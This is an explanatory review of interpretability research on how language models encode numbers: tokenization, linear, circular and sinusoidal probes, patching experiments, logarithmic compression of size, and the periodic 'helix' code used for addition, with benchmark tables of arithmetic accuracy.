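# How precisely language models represent large numbers internally

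## How language models read long numbers, and how precision is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. It has no separate arithmetic unit. It turns the digits of an input number into vectors, transforms the vectors in many steps, and writes an answer one digit or a small group of digits at a time. Researchers examine these vectors to learn how the network represents a number, and how precisely.

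When small language models multiply long numbers, their wrong answers are often close to the right one. For example, the product of 4,738 and 6,215 is 29,446,670. A model that answers 29,416,670 gets only the fourth digit wrong and misses by 0.1%. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems with factors of one to four digits, and allowed them to write only the answer. Qwen3.5-2B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about two billion parameters, got 56.4% of them right. Its wrong answers missed by 1.1% on average.

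A language model's mistakes in arithmetic with large numbers could have two explanations. Its vectors may represent the numbers only roughly, losing the fine detail before any calculation starts. Or they may represent every digit well enough, and the model makes mistakes when carrying and when combining many digits at once. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how a number enters the network and defining precision in a way that applies to vectors.

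### Tokens

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A common word is usually one token, but how many tokens a number takes depends on the model. Bolton and colleagues note that the Qwen models and Google's Gemma give each digit its own token, while Meta's Llama 3 puts up to three digits into one. Mistral's open models also use one token per digit. The string 4738 is therefore four tokens for Qwen and two for Llama 3. Any number below 1,000 is a single token in Llama 3, which makes such numbers convenient to study and helps explain why so many experiments stop at 999.

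When digits are grouped in threes from the left, as in OpenAI's GPT-5, a token's place value depends on how many digits follow it. The token 123 stands for 123,000 in the number 123456, for 12,300 in 12345 and for 1,230 in 1234. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in GPT-5's behaviour when they had several leading models add pairs of equally long numbers, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems per length. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate at lengths divisible by three, where no short group remains at the end.

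Most of GPT-5's mistakes were misalignments, in which the model adds the two numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. For 555,555 + 123,456, the correct sum is 679,011, but if the first number is shifted one place to the left, the result begins 567900. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o mostly shifted numbers by three places, and Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 by one. Bie and colleagues attribute this difference to tokenization. A misaligned sum can be badly wrong even if the model has read every digit correctly, so a wrong sum is not in itself evidence that the model represents the numbers imprecisely.

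Language models write the leading digit of an answer first, but carrying runs from right to left. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) lists this mismatch among the causes of failed addition. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000, so a change of one in the last column alters the answer's first digit and its length. Before writing the first digit, the model needs at least an estimate of what the columns to the right will carry over (their carry potential).

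### Hidden states, layers and attention

The network looks up one vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state, or the residual stream at that point. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a smaller relative of the model above, which has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 components.

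Part of each layer processes every position separately. The other main part, attention, adds to each position a mixture of information from earlier tokens, weighted by relevance. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a model specially trained to multiply, in which attention selects the pairs of digits that need to be multiplied together and stores their partial products at earlier tokens, from which later positions retrieve them.

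In these models, information flows only forward through the text, so the hidden state at the first digit of a number cannot reflect the digits after it. The hidden state at the last digit reflects the earlier digits only to the extent that attention has transferred information about them to that position. A ten-digit number occupies ten positions in Qwen and four in Llama 3, so no single vector has to represent the whole number, and a measurement at one position may reveal little about the information available to the network.

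### Probes and interventions

A hidden state is a list of a thousand or more unlabeled numbers. To read a quantity from it, researchers train a probe, a small function that takes the hidden state as input and returns, for example, a value or a digit. They fit the probe on the hidden states for some input numbers and test it on others.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses a weighted sum of the components as its estimate of the number. It suits a representation in which size grows along a single direction. A circular probe computes two weighted sums, treats them as the coordinates of a point and gets the number from the point's angle, much as the angle of a clock hand gives the time. A sinusoidal probe uses several waves with different periods and finds the number that fits them all.

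The choice of probe can greatly affect how precise a model's representation appears. Suppose a model places the digits 0 to 9 at equal distances around a circle. A circular probe can read each digit without error, because every digit has its own position. A linear probe can account for at most about 63% of the variance in the digit's value, because 9 sits right beside 0. Someone who tried only the linear probe would wrongly conclude that the model represents the digit only approximately.

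A probe's accuracy sets only a lower bound on what the hidden state encodes. A probe may fail because it has the wrong functional form, because its training set was too small, or because the information is at another token.

Even when a probe succeeds, the network may never use the information the probe finds. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) attach this caveat to their own probing results in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. A flexible probe may also do part of the computation itself. Given a hidden state that contains two numbers, it can learn to add them, and its output will look like a sum the model computed.

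Interventions test whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher changes the hidden state mid-run and checks whether the output changes as predicted. A common form, patching, replaces the hidden state with one from another run. Suppose the first run's input contains 47 and the second's contains 52. If patching the second run's hidden state into the first makes the model continue as though its input contained 52, the patched vector carries information that the later layers use.

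Mohsenvand shifted hidden states instead of fully replacing them. After extra training, Qwen3.5-0.8B could read small images and perform single steps of column arithmetic, such as adding two digits and an incoming carry. Mohsenvand averaged the hidden states over all steps with the same result, then shifted the hidden state of one step by the difference between the averages for two results. Applied after layer 20, this shift changed the output to the intended result in 79 of 80 addition steps and all 80 multiplication steps. Applied after layer 15 or any earlier layer, it changed none.

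The same work also applied the model's final output step to earlier hidden states. Up to layer 15, the top prediction matched the model's final output in at most 13% of cases. Alone, this could mean that the result was already present in another format, but the failure of the early interventions makes it more likely that the model settles the digit late. Interventions have limits too, because a large change can push a hidden state into a region that ordinary inputs never reach, and behaviour there may reveal little about normal operation.

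### Absolute and relative resolution

The resolution of a representation is the smallest difference at which it reliably distinguishes two numbers. Absolute resolution is this difference in units, and relative resolution is the difference as a share of the number. A representation with an absolute resolution of 1 distinguishes 4,738 from 4,739. One with a relative resolution of 1% distinguishes 7 from 8, but near 4,738 it distinguishes only numbers that are at least about 47 apart.

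The same relative error means a larger absolute error as numbers grow. An error of 1% is at most about 100 in a four-digit number and at most about 100 million in a ten-digit one. Rounding to the correct last digit requires an error below half a unit, which is one part in 20,000 near the top of the four-digit range and one part in 20 billion near the top of the ten-digit range.

Papers on number representations often report the correlation between a probe's readings and the true values. A high correlation doesn't show that the probe can recover the low digits, because correlation measures error relative to the spread of the whole range. Suppose the true values are spread evenly between 1,000 and 9,999, and the probe's readings scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1% of the true value. The correlation is 0.9997, but the typical error is about 60, and rounding a reading to the nearest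 whole number gives the right answer only about once in a hundred tries. For ten-digit numbers with the same relative scatter, the correlation is still 0.9997, while the typical error is about 60 million.

Relative error, the share of correct digits and the share of exact answers can indicate quite different levels of precision for the same model. In Ni's tests of number tasks with unusually long inputs, GPT-5.4 got 65.2% of the digits right but only 40.2% of the complete answers.

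Precision in this sense is also separate from floating-point precision, the number of bits a computer uses to store each component of a vector. Many models run with 16 bits. In the standard 16-bit format, one component can represent every whole number only up to 2,048, but a hidden state has many components that can together represent much larger numbers. For example, ten components with ten distinguishable levels each are enough to represent any ten-digit number. More bits do not guarantee a precise representation, because the model may not have learned the finer distinctions during training.

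Mohsenvand compared hardware settings on the 2,446 possible steps of the column procedures. The trained model got every step right with both 32 and 16 bits. The model picks its output by score, and the correct output's smallest lead over the highest-scoring wrong output fell only from 3.96 at 32 bits to 3.02 at 16. In a preliminary version of the model, compression to 4 bits turned some leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9, so coarse storage can cause arithmetic errors.

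### How well current models calculate

The strongest models now multiply long numbers reliably when they have room to write out their reasoning. On October 31, 2026, Mohsenvand tested three of them at high reasoning settings on 220 problems, 20 for each length. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product exactly right, with factors of up to 20 digits each, as well as every sum of numbers up to 100 digits long. They made errors only on sums of 300- or 1,000-digit numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave complete answers to the sums they got wrong, with between 1 and 637 incorrect digits, while most of Gemini's failures happened because it ran out of its 32,768-token allowance. In describing the test, Mohsenvand mentions no calculators or other tools for these models.

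When a model uses a tool for arithmetic, the calculation happens outside the network. In addition tests by Bie and colleagues, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code avoided the steep drop in accuracy that the other models showed as the numbers got longer. Its errors occurred when it did not use the code or miscopied the result.

Results differ when models answer without written reasoning, especially for multiplication. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested 2025 models on whole and decimal numbers with up to 15 significant digits, using 500 problems per task. They told the models not to use tools but could not verify that the closed models complied. The table gives the percentage of exact answers for the models they tested both with and without written reasoning.

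| Model | Addition and subtraction, little or no reasoning | Addition and subtraction, long reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, long reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2 | 84.0 | 13.6 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 18.2 | 64.2 |

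GPT-5 used an average of 8,749 tokens per multiplication with long reasoning and 21 with minimal reasoning. Its answers with minimal reasoning were mostly wrong but seldom far off. Kreitner and colleagues also computed a score that corresponds roughly to the share of the 15 digits that are right before the first error, and these answers averaged 30.9%. Exact answers score 100%, so the wrong ones averaged about 20%, or three correct leading digits. The much smaller model in the opening example showed the same pattern.

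Accuracy in multiplication depends heavily on the length of the factors. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B, which is far larger than the small Qwen models, ten solved examples before each problem, and it got 90.6% of products right without written reasoning when the factors had only four digits. Small models fail at shorter lengths. In tests by Bolton and colleagues, Gemma 4 E2B, answering directly, solved 40% of the products of two two-digit numbers and 0.8% of those with a three-digit and a four-digit factor.

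Most measurements of models' internals come from modest-sized open models working in this direct way, and many use numbers below 1,000. A representation that works well in these models for three-digit numbers may or may not be precise enough for ten-digit ones.

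## Codes for size on a linear or logarithmic scale

In the simplest code for a number, the hidden state's position along one direction represents the number's size. On a linear scale, the hidden state moves the same distance along that direction for every unit added, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1,010 and 1,020. On a logarithmic scale, it moves the same distance for every doubling, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1,010 and 2,020.

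### Resolution on the two scales

With suitable units, a linear probe's reading for a number x is x + e in a linear code and log2(x) + e in a logarithmic one, where e is an error. The error comes from flaws in the probe and from everything else that moves the hidden state along the direction the probe reads, such as the words around the number. It doesn't vary randomly like the noise of a measuring instrument, because a model computes the same hidden state every time it processes the same text.

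If the error in a linear code has the same typical size for every number, so does the error in the estimate. Absolute resolution is therefore constant, and relative resolution improves as numbers grow. A typical error of 50, for example, makes 7 and 8 indistinguishable but is only one part in 100 million of 5 billion.

In a logarithmic code, a reading of log2(x) with error e decodes to 2^(log2(x) + e), which equals x times 2^e. The factor 2^e does not depend on x, so the relative resolution is constant and the absolute error grows in proportion to x. For small errors the factor is about 1 + 0.69e, so a 1% error in the number corresponds to an error of about 0.014 in log2(x).

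Neither scale suits exact arithmetic on long numbers. A linear code for every whole number of up to ten digits has to fit ten billion distinguishable positions on one line. A logarithmic code needs even finer precision because it places large numbers closer together. A probe would need log2(x) to within about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to round to the correct whole number near the top of the ten-digit range.

### Reading the size of long numbers

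Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) ran an early test over a wide range of numbers in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They wrote 9,000 problems that each added two numbers of equal length, with 1,000 problems for each length from 2 to 10 digits. They gave these to LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which all use one token per digit. At every layer, they trained linear probes to predict the first number from the activations at its last digit, the second number from the activations at its last digit, and the answer the model was about to give from the activations at the end of the question. They used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights so that the probe relies less on chance patterns in its training data.

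Zhu and colleagues had their probes predict log2(x) in every experiment, for numerical stability. The word "linearly" in their title means that the probe computes this logarithm as a weighted sum of components. Their result therefore supports a logarithmic size code, but it does not show whether a probe for x itself would have done better or worse.

The readings correlated strongly with the true values at all layers, but fewer than half came within 1% of the true value at any layer. The middle layers gave the most precise readings.

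Length alone accounts for much of the high correlation. Numbers with 2 to 10 digits span a factor of a billion, while numbers of the same length differ by at most a factor of ten. A probe that detected only the number of digits and gave one fixed estimate per length would explain about 99% of the variance in log2(x) on such a dataset, but its estimate would be within 1% of the true value for only about one number in a hundred.

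The readings from the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B looked much like that, falling into horizontal bands, one for each number of digits. By layer 10 they lay close to a straight line, and by layer 30 the errors had grown again. However, the probes detected more than length. They did clearly worse when Zhu and colleagues trained them to predict an unrelated random number with the same number of digits.

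A more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 intermediate units, brought no clear improvement, but finer information may still have been present. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used sinusoidal probes to recover whole numbers from single-token vectors with very high accuracy. These probes did better than the type that Zhu and colleagues used.

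Zhu and colleagues also probed eight-digit numbers token by token. At each token, the probe had to predict the number formed by the digits so far, such as 12 at the second token of 12345678 and 123 at the third. The share of predictions within 1% of the correct value fell markedly as this partial number grew, though less in Mistral than in the LLaMA-2 models. Correlation and mean squared error hardly changed.

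A logarithmic code with constant error does not predict this decline, because a margin of 1% is equally hard to meet at every size. Either the relative precision got worse, or the test got harder for the probes. A harder test could plausibly explain part of the decline. Among 1,000 eight-digit numbers, each two-digit beginning occurs about 11 times, so a probe can learn each one separately, but few six-digit beginnings occur more than once.

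The three models also became much worse at addition once the numbers had six digits, and the accuracy of the LLaMA-2 models fell most. Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be linked to the declining precision of the readings. The evidence for that link is weak, since longer sums also require the model to align more digits and handle more carries.

### What the network uses when it adds

To test whether the model uses the encoded values, Zhu and colleagues patched hidden states in Mistral-7B, which could solve most four-digit additions. Given 5,678 + 1,234, the model answers 6,912. In a second run, they changed the first number to 9,999, which makes the answer 11,233. They then copied the hidden state at one digit of 9,999 into the first run at layer 8.

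When Mistral added 5,678 and 1,234, each digit token affected the answer only through its own place value. Replacing the hidden state at the last digit of 5,678 with the one from 9,999 changed the answer to 6,913, the sum for 5,679. A probe can read the whole value 9,999 from the replacement state, so the answer should have been 11,233 if the later layers took the first number from it. Patching the first digit instead gave 10,912, the sum for 9,678, and patching the third gave 6,932, the sum for 5,698.

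A probe could also read the size of a number at every later token of the question. Patching the non-digit tokens changed almost nothing, except at the last token, where the model seems to assemble its answer. So the model does not use the size for the sum at many of the positions where a probe can read it.

Size did influence the answer in another experiment. While the model wrote, Zhu and colleagues shifted its hidden states along the direction their probe used to predict the answer. Shifting layers 14 to 19 worked best, making the answer larger in 73% of 1,000 problems. For example, the answer to 2,936 + 3,519 rose from 6,455 to 12,515. The same shift in the first six layers produced gibberish, and in layers 25 to 30 it left this answer unchanged.

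This measure of success ignores how much larger the answer became. When Zhu and colleagues shifted the hidden state by the amount that should have produced a chosen new value, the model kept giving its original answer. Their probe may have found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examined probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had already found a direction that changes the model's output. A probe that fails to steer the model there has therefore found the wrong direction, even if it predicts the year well. Zhu and colleagues might likewise have controlled sums more finely with a different direction.

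The patching result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't involve a probe. In four-digit addition, Mistral-7B computes with the individual digits, and a coarse reading of a number's size cannot by itself cause a wrong digit.

### Size readings in mixed notation and in scientific text

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580?" The 11,200 pairs contained numbers of two to nine digits, and each pair had one number in scientific notation. They trained ridge probes to predict log2(x) on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

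In Mistral-7B, the best probe explained over 99.8% of the variance, and its median error was 2.3% of the number. If the errors follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the probe's readings are within 1% of the number.

Yuchi and colleagues attribute the low error to probes that had overfitted to one narrow prompt format. A probe trained on ordinary decimals explained only 56% of the variance for numbers in scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation explained only 34% for ordinary decimals. On numbers from arXiv papers, the R² was 0.51 and the median error was 19.06%, or about 900 for a number near 4,738. Numbers have many roles in such papers, and Yuchi and colleagues suggest the model may represent these roles along different directions, which a single linear probe would miss.

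They also used the size readings to decide which number of a pair was larger. In all seven models this worked no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%, a much larger gap than Mistral's 2.3% median error suggests. A separate probe at the end of the question, trained only to say which number is larger, was right in 93.5% to 98.9% of cases, depending on the model. It also did worse on close pairs, but in four models it was much more robust than the size readings. These models seem to compute the comparison internally, instead of only representing two rough sizes from which it could be inferred.

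Yet the same models scored only 50% to 70% when they had to write the answer after seeing one solved example. GPT-4.1, whose hidden states are not public, scored 94%. Part of the gap comes from copying the solved example. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, apparently because the correct answer in the example came second. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2 switched to the first. They report 100% accuracy when both numbers are in the same notation. The quality of the representations also matters, since models whose probes did better in the first three layers tended to give more accurate written answers.

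Written answers generally got worse for longer numbers, but comparisons based on the probes did not. A logarithmic code with constant relative error would produce the probe result, at least up to nine digits.

Yuchi and colleagues then trained the models further on the task, which raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. Accuracy reached 94.8% when they also trained the models to make the comparison easy to read from their hidden states. They take this as evidence that better representations improve the written answers. Training for more accurate size readings did not help.

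### How strongly the scale is compressed

A probe trained to predict log2(x) cannot show whether the network uses a linear or logarithmic scale, because a weighted sum of thousands of components can often fit either one. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, therefore compared two methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, without using the values of the numbers. Partial least squares (PLS) uses those values to find a direction that varies with them.

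They took numbers from 1 to 20 and from bands of 40 around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. The model had to repeat each number, and they recorded the hidden state just before it did. They then calculated an index, the factor by which the gap between neighbouring bands grows at each step. The index is 10 on a linear scale, where each gap is ten times as large as the one before, and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where all gaps are equal. Values below 1 mean even stronger compression than on a logarithmic scale.

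| Model | Index with PCA | Index with PLS |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

In five of the six models, the PLS index is far below 10, so PLS shows compression as PCA does. An index of 2, for example, means that position grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the number. Mistral is the exception, but its value has a standard deviation of 8.28. AlQuabeh and colleagues' conclusion that PCA reveals a compression that PLS hides is therefore too strong.

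PLS tends to make the scale look more linear because its targets were the numbers themselves. When numbers cluster around powers of ten, nearly all the variance in their values comes from the highest band, so PLS favours any direction that sets this band apart. The PCA index for LLaMA-3.1-8B is also weak evidence about the scale, because the main direction hardly followed the order of the numbers (a rank correlation of 0.41).

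Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used smaller numbers but avoided choosing a single direction. Weber's law, from the study of human perception, states that the smallest noticeable difference between two magnitudes is a fixed share of their size, which is the behavioural counterpart of a constant relative resolution. Cacioli placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences each, averaged the hidden states for each number and measured the distance between the two averages in each of the 325 pairs.

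In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, differences in log(x) predicted these distances better than differences in x at all 16 layers of the upper half. At Llama's best layers, the logarithmic scale explained 83% to 88% of the variance and the linear scale 14% to 32%. When Cacioli separated the effects of size and length, log size accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance and the number of digits for 8% to 15%.

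Of these two models, only Llama behaved in line with Weber's law. Cacioli asked both to compare quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75% of the time when the larger quantity was 5% greater than the smaller, and 89% of the time when it was three times as large. Its estimated threshold was a difference of 20%, which is within the human range of 10% to 25%, but the confidence interval runs from 4% to 36%. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference. Qwen2.5-7B, a third model that Cacioli added later, behaved like Llama.

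Mistral's result is weak evidence of how the model represents numbers. In the same experiment it scored 50% even on pairs of ordinary numerals such as 47 and 83, because it favoured one answer position. In a later study by Cacioli, the same model compared numerals with at least 99.9% accuracy, so the format of the question probably caused the failure. Llama also scored 99.9% on numerals, so a threshold of 20% evidently does not limit a model when it can compare digits.

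Cacioli then shifted hidden states along the direction that best predicted log size. In Llama, this shift at layer 5 affected comparisons about four times as much as shifts in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, it had hardly more effect than a random shift. The direction is uncertain because Cacioli estimated its 4,096 weights from only 26 numbers.

The derivation of constant relative resolution also assumed that the error is constant along the logarithmic scale. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* by measuring how much the hidden state for each of the same 26 numbers varied across the five sentences. The variation along the main size direction shrank as the numbers grew. The fitted trends imply that the variation at 1,000 was about a quarter of its value at 1 in the two instruction-tuned models, and a little over half in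 the base version of Llama.

If this spread were the only source of error, relative resolution would improve from 1 to 1,000, because absolute error would grow more slowly than the number. But five sentences give only a rough estimate of the spread. The spread also correlated with how common each number is in text, at about 0.84. Common numbers appear in more varied contexts, which may widen their spread without making them harder to tell apart.

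### Jumps where numbers gain a digit

A smooth logarithmic scale would put almost the same distance between 9 and 10 as between 10 and 11. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) found an extra gap wherever the number of digits changes. In six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as the average step nearby. Around 15, the comparison point, the ratio was close to 1. Whether two numbers lay on the same side of 10 explained another 5% to 27% of the variance in distances, beyond what log size explained.

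The improvement from adding such a gap was 3.9 to 12.7 times as large around 100 as around 10, but slight at 150. The larger improvement around 100 may come partly from the choice of numbers, because the same extra gap stands out more among numbers whose logarithms are close together. The test at 100 used numbers from 70 to 130, less than a twofold range, while the test at 10 used numbers from 4 to 20, a fivefold range.

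Cacioli suggests that additional tokens amplify the effect, but the effect does not require them. Llama-3 encodes each of these numbers as a single token, yet its hidden states show the jump at both places. The model can learn the difference in length from how these tokens appear in its training data.

The jumps also complicate the results for longer numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues chose numbers close to powers of ten, whose length almost determines their size. As a control, they gave the models random letter strings of the same lengths. In Pythia and Mistral, these strings also lined up largely by length along the main direction, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and an index of 0.53 to 0.60. Length alone can therefore produce what looks like a compressed number line in some models, although the strings did not line up this way in GPT-2 Large.

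An extra gap between lengths makes it easier to tell 99 from 100. It gives no help with two ten-digit numbers.

### Counting characters in a line

A model can tell the length of a written number from its digits, a complication that doesn't arise when the model has to count a quantity itself. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although the text never states the count.

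Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for this count, where a feature is a direction in the hidden state that becomes active under particular conditions. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Overall, the features cover wider ranges as the count grows. Like a logarithmic code, this represents small counts more finely than large ones, but Gurnee and colleagues do not report that the width grows in strict proportion to the count.

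A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count. But when Gurnee and colleagues trained a separate probe for each count from 1 to 150, the typical error was 5 characters, which is enough to misjudge whether a short word fits.

They also explain why a single straight direction would represent the counts poorly. To keep neighbouring counts distinguishable, each step must exceed the noise, and 150 such steps would make the vectors for high counts far longer than those for low ones. The network also rescales its vectors between operations, which squeezes points on a line together. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead arranges the counts along a curve that winds through about six dimensions, which keeps the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts apart.

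When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count within these six dimensions with another count, the model changed its line-break decision accordingly. They could thus set a chosen value using a curve, which Zhu and colleagues could not do using a single direction.

The network combines several components to get a more precise answer than any one of them could give. Several attention heads (units that each perform one attention operation) compare the count with the width of the line, each with a different offset. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of three heads' outputs separates them. A coarse size code therefore need not limit the precision of the final result if the network can combine outputs from several heads that each fail to distinguish different values.

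### Where the compression comes from

Text contains far more small numbers than large ones, which could explain a logarithmic scale. If each whole number n appeared in proportion to 1/n, the numbers from 10 to 99 would together be about as common as those from 100 to 999. A code that gives equal space to equally common groups would then be logarithmic, because the running total of 1/n grows as the logarithm of n. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) derives a logarithmic code from number frequencies in a similar way, for an idealized model with a single number line.

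Cacioli counted about 6 million occurrences of whole numbers up to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that the frequency of the number n falls roughly as n to the power −0.77. Under the equal-room rule, position would then grow as n to the power 0.23. The distances Cacioli measured in language models fitted a power of 0.01, which is practically a logarithm. The rule therefore predicts compression, but less than Cacioli measured.

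Frequency alone also does not put other words in order. Cacioli matched the 26 numbers with 26 equally common nouns, and the distances between the nouns followed their meanings rather than their frequencies. The skew in number frequencies may still determine how much room a model gives to each part of the scale. Testing this directly would require training models on text with altered number frequencies, which Cacioli did not do.

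Small and round numbers dominate training text, and Ni notes that long numbers are far rarer. The model therefore has fewer examples from which to learn a stable code for long numbers, whether linear or logarithmic. This could also reduce the relative precision for long numbers, as in the token-by-token results of Zhu and colleagues.

The choice of analysis also affects which kinds of single neurons are found. Wu and colleagues searched 17 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to the size of a number. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity steadily rises or falls with size. When they used a criterion that allowed other shapes, they also found neurons that respond most strongly to numbers in a middle range, like the count features in Claude. Every model had such neurons, but in the Qwen models few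 or none were among the 30 best.

These results make it unlikely that the compression is merely an artifact of logarithmic probes. The compression also appears in distances between hidden states, measured without a probe, and for numbers up to 1,000 the effect of log size is several times that of digit count. The measured strength of the compression depends on the method. The evidence is weaker for longer numbers because it comes mostly from probes trained on logarithms and from numbers near powers of ten.

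The vectors also contain more than size. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) had models judge how similar pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 are. Their judgments combined closeness in size, on a partly logarithmic scale, with the number of digit edits needed to turn one numeral into the other. By the second measure, 101 and 901 are close because they differ by only one digit.

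*MoMaTune* (2026) compared edits to different digits of numbers such as 0.4271. Changing the first digit by one alters the value a thousand times as much as changing the fourth by one. If size dominated the vectors, changing the first digit should move them much further than changing the fourth. It moved them only 2.04 times as far in Qwen3-14B, 1.65 times in Mistral-7B and 1.12 times in Gemma 4 12B. Most of the movement therefore reflects that a digit changed, and little of it reflects that digit's place value.

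## Periodic codes and the number helix

The last digit of a number repeats every ten steps, so 7, 17 and 4,737 all end in 7. A periodic code can show this shared digit by placing numbers on circles, whereas a code that records only size cannot. On a circle of period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360a/T degrees, so a and a + T share the same point. A vector can store that point in two components, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

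A number's position on a circle gives its residue, the remainder after division by the circle's period. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 article by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of 17, which sits at 1 on the period-2 circle, 2 on the period-5 circle, 7 on the period-10 circle and 17 on the period-100 circle.

Researchers look for such circles with a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods. They apply it to a model's vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on, in order, and check which periods stand out.

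### The helix formula

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B and two older open models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Pythia-6.9B. Each model had to directly answer all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Every number and answer is a single token in all three models. Llama got 98.0% of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

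In GPT-J's hidden states after the first layer, the periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. The hidden states for 0 to 99 also varied along one main direction that followed the size of the number almost linearly. Kantamneni and Tegmark put both findings into one formula:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The list in brackets has nine entries: a linear term, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four periods. Only eight of them vary, because sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number a. The matrix C, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted separately for each layer, turns these entries into a hidden state. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, a curve that goes round a circle while it climbs along a line. They call the four-period version, in which the circles share one line, a generalized helix.

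The helix fit includes a period of 100 partly because that component was strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten. The numbers from 0 to 99 go round the period-100 circle exactly once, so a fit to them cannot show whether the code repeats after 100 or just follows some curve that bends back on itself.

The formula may not extend to longer numbers in this form. When Kantamneni and Tegmark included numbers up to 360, the position along GPT-J's main direction jumped at 100. They concluded that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space, so they kept to numbers of up to two digits. Cacioli later found similar jumps at 10 and 100 in newer models.

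### Patching with the fitted helix

To test whether the network uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the formula's prediction instead of a real hidden state. For example, while the model processes 61 + 45, they could replace the hidden state at 61 with the formula's prediction for 23. If the formula captures what the network uses, the score of the answer 68 should rise about as much as it does when they patch in the real hidden state for 23.

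They compared the helix with three other summaries of the hidden state: its nine main PCA components, the circles without the linear term, and a polynomial with nine powers of a. For each summary, they measured the largest rise in the right answer's score at any layer of GPT-J, averaged over 100 pairs of problems. The table gives this rise as a percentage of the rise from the real hidden state, so a summary above 100% worked better than the real hidden state.

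| Task | PCA | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a + b | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

For addition, the helix reproduces 86% of the effect of the real hidden state. This is more than PCA achieves with the nine directions that hold the most variation. Removing the linear term reduces the effect only slightly, so most of it comes from the circles. The polynomial, which can fit any smooth code for size but not the short periods, reaches only 37%.

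The helix still outperformed PCA when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it on 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%. As a control, they shuffled the numbers before fitting, and patching with the resulting helix had no effect. Removing the helix's directions from the hidden state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state.

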